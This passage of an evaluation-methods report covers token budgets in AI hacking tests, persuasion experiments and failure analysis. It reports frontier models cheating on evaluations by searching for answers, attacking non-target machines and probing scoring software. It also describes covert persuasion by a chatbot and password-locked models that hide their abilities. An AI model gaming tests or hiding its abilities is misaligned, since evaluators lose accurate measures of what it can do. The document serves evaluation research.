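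This advice doesn't suit every model or budget. On FrontierMath with a total budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens each than with a single long run. One million tokens may not have been enough for the harder problems.

### Hacking with 50 million tokens

Of the three domains, only hacking has good data on budgets. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published a joint study using separate sets of private hacking tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They ran models released before and during November 2025.

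A larger token budget had rarely helped earlier models, which lost track of their progress and struggled to recover from mistakes. The newer models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In UK AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. On about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

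The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. But older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, and the newer ones gained more, so at least part of the difference probably comes from the models.

In the later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the token limit.

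The hacking data came from separate runs with different models and no condition without feedback, so the contrast between hacking and medicine isn't a controlled comparison. But TerminalBench, whose tasks also involve working on a command line, was part of the controlled experiment, and its curves kept rising both with and without feedback. The hacking results are therefore probably not entirely due to the way UK AISI collected them.

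Logarithmic gains get expensive, since each equal step up in success costs twice as much as the one before. Irregular proposed a measure to help testers decide when to stop:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

The cost per success is high at very low token budgets because very few runs succeed. It falls as more runs succeed, then rises again as the extra tokens go into runs that fail anyway. In a hypothetical case, an attempt costs $2 at 10 million tokens and succeeds 5% of the time, so each success costs $40. At 50 million tokens, an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, so each success costs about $33. At 100 million tokens, an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 35% of the time, so each success costs about $57.

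UK AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own data and suggest that testers use it to choose a budget. This helps avoid wasting money and shows what an attack would cost someone who wants value for money, but it doesn't show the limit of a model's ability. In the example, the success rate is still rising after the cheapest point, and an intelligence agency would willingly pay $57 for a break-in. Real costs were in a similar range. No UK AISI run cost as much as $60, and Irregular's averages went from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

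Newer models can use even larger budgets. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network where the designers planted no attack route. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

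A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of those GPT-6.2 Astra runs before they finished, and the model would have looked far less capable. The test was also easier than a real attack because no human defenders responded and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had planned. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar token budget, it failed because it lacked ability, or at least lacked something that more tokens would not have provided.

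### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks

Long tasks need more tokens. To find out how many more, UK AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. It compared these with the time a skilled person would need. The result was a power law:

tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

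A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7. Using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task makes it less likely that the pattern comes from agents wasting tokens on long tasks.

UK AISI also gives a rough guide in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are best treated as very loose, because they rise about a thousandfold from a minute to an hour, which is only 60 times as long, and an exponent of 1 or less would give a rise of at most 60 times. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and the trend can't include tasks that no agent has solved.

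Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million is then enough for tasks of up to 2.5 hours if b is 1, or 3.7 hours if b is 0.7. A 20-hour task would need between 8 million and 20 million tokens, so a model would score zero on it however skilled it was. Similarly, UK AISI found that no model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

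The power law also helps explain why the curves for whole benchmarks are so smooth. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs on a given task tend to use fairly similar numbers of tokens. Each task therefore has its own S-shaped curve, which stays near zero and then climbs quite steeply. Different tasks' curves climb at different budgets, so averaging many of them gives a steady rise.

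Tests with small token budgets are still useful. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, although the full evaluation allowed 50 million per run. But they couldn't easily predict which new tasks the next generation would solve, and that is usually what testers of dangerous capabilities most want to know.

### Time horizons at two budgets

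If a cap removes the longest tasks, it also shortens the time horizon. UK AISI measures hacking horizons at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the usual 50%. For the best models in its mid-2026 analysis, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5 months.

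The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. UK AISI said in May that success rates without the cap were too high for it to calculate horizons. The later estimate uses a statistical method that can produce a finite answer in such cases, but any horizon beyond 12 hours is an extrapolation.

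Even so, the change is big enough to matter for separability. Going from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings. UK AISI had earlier estimated that hacking horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger budget raised the horizon by as much as about 13 months of progress would. If testers gave a model 50 million tokens in one domain and 2.5 million in another, two equal abilities could look about a year apart, roughly the gap that the separability argument relies on.

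UK AISI keeps the low cap to make results comparable over time, and its July 2026 results for 70 hacking tasks still used 2.5 million tokens per attempt. This is sensible for following a trend if all models benefit about equally from larger budgets. But McFadyen and colleagues found that on hacking tasks, newer models gained much more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to succeed.

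This pattern may not hold outside hacking. The same researchers found little or no sign of it on SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that newer models can use larger budgets before they plateau, but finds no consistent trend in how much they gain per token. If newer models get better at using large budgets mainly in hacking, a fixed token cap will understate progress in hacking more than in other domains.

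### One cap for every domain

The effect of a shared token limit depends on the domain. At 16,000 tokens, a HealthBench score is close to the highest that the model will reach in this scaffold, but a hacking score would reveal almost nothing about how high the model could score. According to *metrics of model ability*, a single score is fine if the curve of score against tokens is flat, but a rising curve needs a measure that accounts for the number of tokens used.

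UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run its code or test its exploit, see that it failed and try again, but it gets no such signal from a medical answer. McFadyen and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, which fits their results reasonably well, though they did not test it directly.

A larger token budget doesn't always help much, even when agents can check their work. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with improving another model through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder competition mathematics, scores plateaued. The agents spent the extra tokens refining their original strategy instead of looking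 for a better one. In METR's test, also on checkable tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

Persuasion tests give a model few chances to check its work, and the conversations are too short for a cap of several million tokens to matter much. A tester could use more tokens by sampling many replies and choosing one with a reward model, but Brown and colleagues, quoted in the METR note, found that this stops helping much after several hundred samples. Their tasks had correct answers, so the finding may not apply to persuasion.

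Self-replication is probably closer to hacking, because an agent can check whether a copy has started on the new machine. The late stages also involve long tasks, which the power law suggests need the most tokens. Other parts give slower feedback. For example, an agent that opens a cloud account with false details may not find out for a week whether the provider has noticed.

A tight token cap would therefore lower scores most on the late stages of replication, where UK AISI's published scores are lowest. A real lack of skill would produce the same pattern. Nobody seems to have published results for replication or persuasion at different token budgets.

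A sweep for replication would cost only around $1,100 per model. This assumes that each of the 11 RepliBench evaluations UK AISI has reported on counts as one task, that models get ten attempts at each with 50 million tokens, and that tokens cost the same as in the institute's average hacking run. If the late-stage scores were still rising at the cap, the published scores would be too low. If they were flat, testers could rule out the token budget and look at the scaffold, the tools or the model itself.

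## Randomised experiments on AI persuasion

Researchers have run very large persuasion experiments that vary factors other than the token budget. They randomly assign participants to different models, prompts or training methods. If one group's opinions then shift more than another's, by more than chance would explain, the assigned difference caused the extra shift.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a chat that lasted two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Measuring opinions beforehand made the estimates more precise because the researchers could adjust for each person's initial opinion.

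The models are now old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The experiments are still useful because they measured several kinds of elicitation in the same unit.

### The levers in one unit

The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect. The baselines come mainly from the version that Hackenburg and colleagues later published in *Science*.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it | Relative gain |
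|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Best prompt instead of a basic one | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Reward model, on open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, on frontier models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 | about 40% |

Personalisation means giving the model information about the participant, such as their age, their politics and the reasons for their view. The last row compares GPT-4o versions from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers treat as equal in scale and different only in post-training.

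The study's best-known finding is that post-training and prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and 27% respectively. These are relative gains, and reading them as percentage points would overstate them more than tenfold. The 27% is the increase from an effect of 8.34 points with the basic prompt to 10.60 with the best one. The 51% seems to come from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 with the reward model.

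The gains also look very large when converted into training compute, as Davidson and colleagues did for other techniques. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the difference between the two GPT-4o versions is equivalent to using about 160 times more compute. Uncertainty in the 1.59 estimate alone gives a range of about 40 to 1,900 times. The figure is so large mainly because persuasion improves slowly with scale.

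The best of the eight prompts told the model to provide facts and evidence. Two others, based on well-known theories of persuasion, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One had the model appeal to the participant's moral values, and the other had it ask about the participant's views before arguing. A tester who chose either of these because of the theory behind it would have lowered the model's score.

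The facts prompt also helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o, so a test that used only the basic prompt would have made these models look more alike than they were. With the facts prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. The share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

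To estimate how persuasive a combination of the levers could be, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose settings were predicted to be most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all the conditions tested. The average setup therefore fell at least 6.5 points short of the achievable effect, which is probably the closest thing to a measured elicitation gap for persuasion.

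### How much post-training leaves to bring out

A model's persuasion score seems to depend heavily on how its developer post-trained it. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models identical post-training, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute. Among models that developers had post-trained differently, the rise was only 0.32 points and could easily have been zero. The newer version of GPT-4o was 2.7 points more persuasive than Grok-3, although Grok-3 probably took about 12 times as much compute to train.

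Newer models also differ in persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The ranking doesn't show whether scale, post-training or something else caused the differences.

If post-training alone could add 3.50 points to GPT-4o, then the August 2024 version had persuasive ability that tests of it did not bring out. Outside testers could not have found this ability, because only OpenAI could redo the post-training. A low persuasion score in an uneven profile could therefore mean that the developer's post-training happened not to help with persuasion.

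The reward-model results point the other way, at least for frontier models. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations. It picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from 12 candidates per turn in one experiment and 20 in another. Selecting replies this way added 2.32 points for open models but only 0.63 for frontier models, which gained 0.80 points in one experiment and nothing in the other.

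This method therefore added little to the persuasiveness of frontier models, but that does not show that persuasion had reached a plateau. Choosing the best of 12 replies helps only if the replies differ, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models may write more consistent replies. The candidates at each turn also came from the same prompt, so the reward model could not switch from storytelling to statistics halfway through a conversation. The researchers think their result is probably a lower bound on what reward models can do.

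Fine-tuning open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion, though it did make the models more accurate. Copying successful conversations may be a weak method because a conversation can succeed thanks to an open-minded participant.

Stronger methods now exist, such as reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely instead of filtering what it writes. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a persuader against a simulated listener. After each turn, they read the listener's beliefs from the probabilities that the simulating model assigns to different answers. This gives the persuader feedback throughout the conversation, at a lower cost than any experiment on people could.

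Success with a simulated listener may not carry over to people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) finds that rewarding a model only for changing the listener's beliefs makes it more persuasive, but also makes it invent more. Against stubborn listeners in one set of games, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. In a 2025 experiment with real participants, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model trained on simulated listeners might have learned a trick that works mostly on other models, and finding out would require testing it on people.

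### AI against expert persuaders

Early studies found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 whose results varied widely. Most of the variation came from the choice of model and from two choices in the test design, the topic and whether people had a conversation or read a single message.

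In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much tougher comparison. They used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with the facts prompt that had worked best in 2025. The human persuaders got money, practice and advance notice. The elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, also chose the issues.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
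|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation, plus practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last two leads aren't directly comparable. The 4.6-point lead comes from an analysis that pools several studies, while the 4.1-point lead comes from comparing coached debaters with AI within a single study. Measured within that study, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching.

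Over two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any stage. Their gain of 1.0 point was not statistically significant.

These results show that a score measured against people depends on how well the testers elicit those people's abilities. AI's lead over random members of the public was about twice its lead over coached debaters, with no comparable change in the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models only a good prompt, and didn't use a reward model or train them to persuade, so the lead could have been larger.

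Even within persuasion, the best method depends on the outcome being measured. For the donation experiment, the researchers replaced the facts prompt with one about what individual donations achieve, because earlier work had found dense factual argument less effective at getting people to act. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. A tester who reused the best prompt for opinions might have found a smaller effect on donations and concluded that AI was better at changing opinions than behaviour.

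### Message length and speed as tools

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed.

Adding a delay was easy, but the models kept missing the word limit. The researchers therefore changed the target every day to bring the overall average back into line:

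next target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 by the halfway point. The AI's next target is then (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. In practice, the constrained AI averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' average.

Constraining the AI made it 4.2 points less persuasive and reduced its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7. Conversations with the constrained and normal versions had about the same number of turns, so the normal AI's advantage did not come from longer conversations.

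This is best understood as an effect of access to a tool. The researchers took away the models' ability to put a page of argument on the screen immediately, much as a hacking test might take away a command line, without making the models less knowledgeable or changing their general strategy. The debaters never had that ability, and the test took away a substitute they might have had elsewhere. It blocked copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. If pasting had been allowed, a campaigner with prepared answers might have narrowed the gap.

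The lead over debaters therefore doesn't show that AI makes better arguments at equal length. But anyone who uses a chatbot to persuade people also gets its speed, so the unconstrained result is more useful for judging risk in text conversations. The advantage could be much smaller in spoken conversation, because nobody can take in 294 words in a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed matters because it lets the AI make more claims. The constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims was a worse predictor. But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the debaters' results. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five, yet they were as persuasive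 as the constrained AI with its 12. Their claims may have been better chosen, or they may have had some other advantage.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) seems at first to contradict the explanation. In the study, GPT-4 tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. When told to be as brief as possible, it wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but its effect did not detectably weaken. When told to persuade without facts or reasoning, it reduced belief by an average of 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

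However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points. In the 2025 political experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that held for conspiracy theories, losing 8.5 claims would reduce persuasion by about 2.6 points, well below what this experiment could detect. The brief GPT-4 also made more claims than the constrained AI in the debating study. Cutting an answer from very long to long may matter less than cutting it to two or three sentences.

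### Open and covert persuasion

The earlier experiments paid people to have a conversation in which the model openly argued for a position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday chatbot use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing this purpose. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

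The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a policy question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The points here measure the share of people in favour, so a 21-point shift could take support from 40% to 61%, whereas points in the Hackenburg studies measure movement along a scale. The open conversation's effect was about 11 times the covert chatbot's when measured in standard deviations, and 21 times when measured in percentage points.

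*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person has to receive a message before they can accept it, which may help explain the difference. Survey experiments make sure people receive the argument by paying them to sit through it. The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to bring up economic policy, which many people rarely do with one. Its small effect could mean that it seldom got the chance to argue, that it argued weakly when it did, or both.

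Suspicion is a less likely explanation. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions before they talked to it reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues tested. The smallest estimated reduction was 2.0 points, nearly as large as the increase from the best prompt in 2025. The covert chatbot's users had no such warning, so if anything they should have been easier to persuade.

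Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for an ordinary chatbot with a hidden slant, but it is less clear for a system that contacts people first or steers the conversation towards its subject. A covert chatbot that did either might have had a larger effect than the 1-point result, which comes from one fairly passive design.

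The effects also shrink over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from their opinion studies, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

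### Why persuasion and replication scores cannot be subtracted

Elicitation works quite differently for persuasion than for hacking. Changes to post-training, the prompt, and the length and speed of replies raised persuasion scores, while hacking scores depend heavily on tools, scaffolds and large token budgets.

The scores also have different zero points and upper limits. A persuasion score of zero means that the conversation persuaded people no more than a chat about a neutral topic, whereas a replication score of zero means that the model failed every task. A persuasion score can also fall below zero if the model moves people away from the position it argues for. Its upper limit depends on people's initial views, since someone who already agrees at 80 out of 100 can move up only 20 points. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who started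 out fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, so the same model would have scored differently with a different audience.

Subtracting a 13-point persuasion effect from a 60% replication score is meaningless. Ranking the two scores against human experts compares an easy part of persuasion with a hard part of replication, though it looks more reasonable than subtraction. AI has beaten champion debaters, but in a test that involved a willing participant, a single conversation and an opinion measured minutes later. The late stages of replication still look difficult for AI in published tests.

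Harder persuasion tasks would involve reaching people who haven't agreed to listen, or changing people's views in ways that last for months. The covert experiment and the follow-up survey come closer to this, and the effects there were 1 or 2 points. Models already did well at the easier parts of replication, such as obtaining money and computing power. The gap between persuasion and replication might look much smaller if testers compared tasks of similar difficulty.

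A fair comparison would need to use the same version of the model in both domains, with refusals removed, and improve the elicitation methods suited to each domain until the score stopped rising. For persuasion, testers would try combinations of prompts, reply lengths and specialised training, and measure their effects on real people. For replication, they would give the model better tools and scaffolds and larger token budgets. Human experts would have to attempt both sets of tasks, and testers would need to either give them the AI's advantages in speed and software or report those advantages separately. Testers would also need to set a threshold for serious harm in each domain, with a particular actor in mind.

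Persuasion would be the more expensive domain to test. In the debating study, about 1,400 conversations with the constrained AI were enough to compare it with the normal AI to within about 1.4 points. Checking whether a score had levelled off would mean narrowing that margin to half a point, which would take about 10,000 conversations per setting. At £12 an hour and 14 minutes per conversation, participants' time alone would cost about £28,000 per setting, compared with the roughly $1,100 estimated earlier for a whole budget sweep on replication. Only the lower-scoring domain needs an upper limit, so a tester who thinks that domain is replication can start with the cheaper sweep.

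## Failed runs and deliberately hidden abilities

A budget sweep can show that a score has stopped rising, but not why the remaining runs failed. The model may lack the skill, or it may have refused, misused a tool or stopped early. Testers can look for the cause in the transcript, the full log of what the model wrote and did. Researchers have also hidden known abilities in models and asked colleagues to recover them. Because the researchers know what the model can do, they can measure how much of that ability each method recovers.

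### Sorting failures by how fixable they look

METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix in a way that works on nearly any task | The agent submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of tokens left | Fix the fault and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix, and more elicitation may not help | The model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then accept the failures that remain |
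| Trade-off | Easy to fix on this task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks only |

The name "real" is a little misleading because the category includes some elicitation failures. METR counts a failure as real even if a better scaffold would prevent it, as long as that scaffold would take a lot of work to build.

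In 2024, METR applied the scheme to GPT-4o, which it had run in a simple scaffold on 77 tasks in software, hacking, machine learning and research. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as trade-offs. The most common types were bad reasoning (28%) and bad plans (16%). In another 12% of the runs, the agent submitted an answer before it had enough information, with most of its tokens unused.

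Each label describes one mistake, and a run that got past it could still have failed later, so the labels don't show that half of the failed runs nearly succeeded. Whether a mistake is fixable is also a judgment. METR suggests signs of a spurious failure, such as that an attentive person with no expertise could spot and correct it. But it had not tested whether failures with these signs are easy to fix, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

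Evaluators can check whether a fault caused a run to fail by fixing the fault and letting the run continue. METR did this with ten failed runs in which GPT-4o had jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. Staff rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one was free of the fault, and repeated this whenever the fault came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

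With only ten runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. METR had also chosen a fault that it expected to be easy to fix. Some of the runs might have succeeded on a second try without any help. When Liu and Han reran hard coding tasks with the same settings, 13% of the outcomes changed. A better experiment would restart each run from the same point with and without the fix.

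If the 40% rate held for all 78 spurious failures, fixing them would turn about 31 of the 152 failed runs into successes. A model that scored 50% would then score about 60%. But to judge an uneven profile, testers need to know whether spurious failures are more common in one domain than another. Suppose a model scores 50% in hacking and 20% in replication, and 20% of its hacking failures and 60% of its replication failures are spurious. If fixes turn 40% of the spurious failures into successes, the scores rise to 54% and 39%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. METR didn't break its count down by domain, so testers can't use it to check whether this happens in practice.

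### Refusals and faulty tasks in later tests

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, is a much larger analysis than METR's count for GPT-4o. It covers 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times.

One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed many of its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three other models tried some tasks and then gave up, telling the user that the task was impossible, asking for help or writing instructions for someone else to follow. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although UK AISI had set it to high.

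Refusals lower a score more when they fall repeatedly on the same tasks than when they are spread randomly across attempts. UK AISI counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once 97% of the time. If it also refuses 30% of its attempts at random, its chance of solving the task falls only to about 91%. But if it always refuses certain tasks, extra attempts don't help on those tasks. The model with the most refusals barely used the command line or Python on seven of ten unsolved tasks that UK AISI examined closely, so its refusals were probably concentrated on particular tasks.

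UK AISI did not fix the refusals and rerun the tests, so it could say only that this model might have scored much higher. UK AISI also scanned transcripts for statements about giving up, and rarely found them in those from either developer's newest model. However, 31% of all transcripts from one of these two models contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

These checks are fairly cheap. UK AISI paid about £30 to have another model search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that price, searching all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100.

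Some runs fail because the task is faulty. When METR read failed runs from its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven tasks that were ambiguous or that required something the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR cautions that this procedure is biased upwards, because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failed runs.

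Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Broken tasks can skew a comparison between domains, however, because hacking and replication tests use different tasks. A few broken ones in the replication set would lower only the replication score.

### Why refusals cost some domains more than others

If a model's refusals have nothing to do with how hard a task is, their effect on its score is simple:

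score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

If a model can solve half the tasks in each of two domains but refuses 40% of those solvable tasks in one domain, it will score 30% there and 50% in the other, even though it is equally skilled in both.

Refusals seem to vary by subject, since developers defend biology more heavily than most other subjects. UK AISI suggests this may be because some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, cover only one type of request, and because a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Even within a subject, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

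By that reasoning, refusals probably lower hacking scores more than persuasion or replication scores. An exploit looks dangerous, although security professionals write them too. Renting a server and copying files onto it looks like ordinary office work, and arguing for a policy looks like campaigning. If so, removing refusals would raise hacking scores the most and could make replication look further behind. Nobody seems to have published refusal rates for one model across all three domains, so this is a guess.

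Testers can avoid much of the problem if the developer cooperates. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards.

### Successes that come from cheating

Testers who read only the failed runs will miss the opposite error, in which a model succeeds at a task without having the skill being tested. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in hacking tests and found that every model it examined had tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic,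 and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing scores, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. But its monitor can miss cases, and asking the models doesn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which UK AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

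The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses AI tools to find and fix cheating in its tests, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much successful cheating can change a score. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff confirmed cheating in 14 of them. Marking those 14 as failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. If METR had counted them as successes and also dropped the seven faulty tasks, the result would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the published figure.

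The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, and the time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated it:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
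| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as in the faster of METR's two trends, this gap equals about 18 months of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks.

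METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for software tasks, since a model that extracts the answer from hidden files hasn't shown that it can write the program. The rule is harder to apply to hacking tasks, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking ability even if it hasn't solved the exercise. Recording a plain failure could understate that ability.

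Cheating probably distorts some domains more than others. Hacking and replication tests usually have an automatic check that a model can try to fool. A persuasion test on real people has no answer key to steal, and the nearest equivalent to cheating is making up facts, which a persuader could also do outside the test. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so two teams could get different amounts of cheating from the same model. Undetected cheating would tend to raise hacking scores and refusals would tend to lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

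### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Transcripts can suggest why a model failed, but they can't show what its score should have been. To get a known answer, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. The natural measure of success is a recovery rate:

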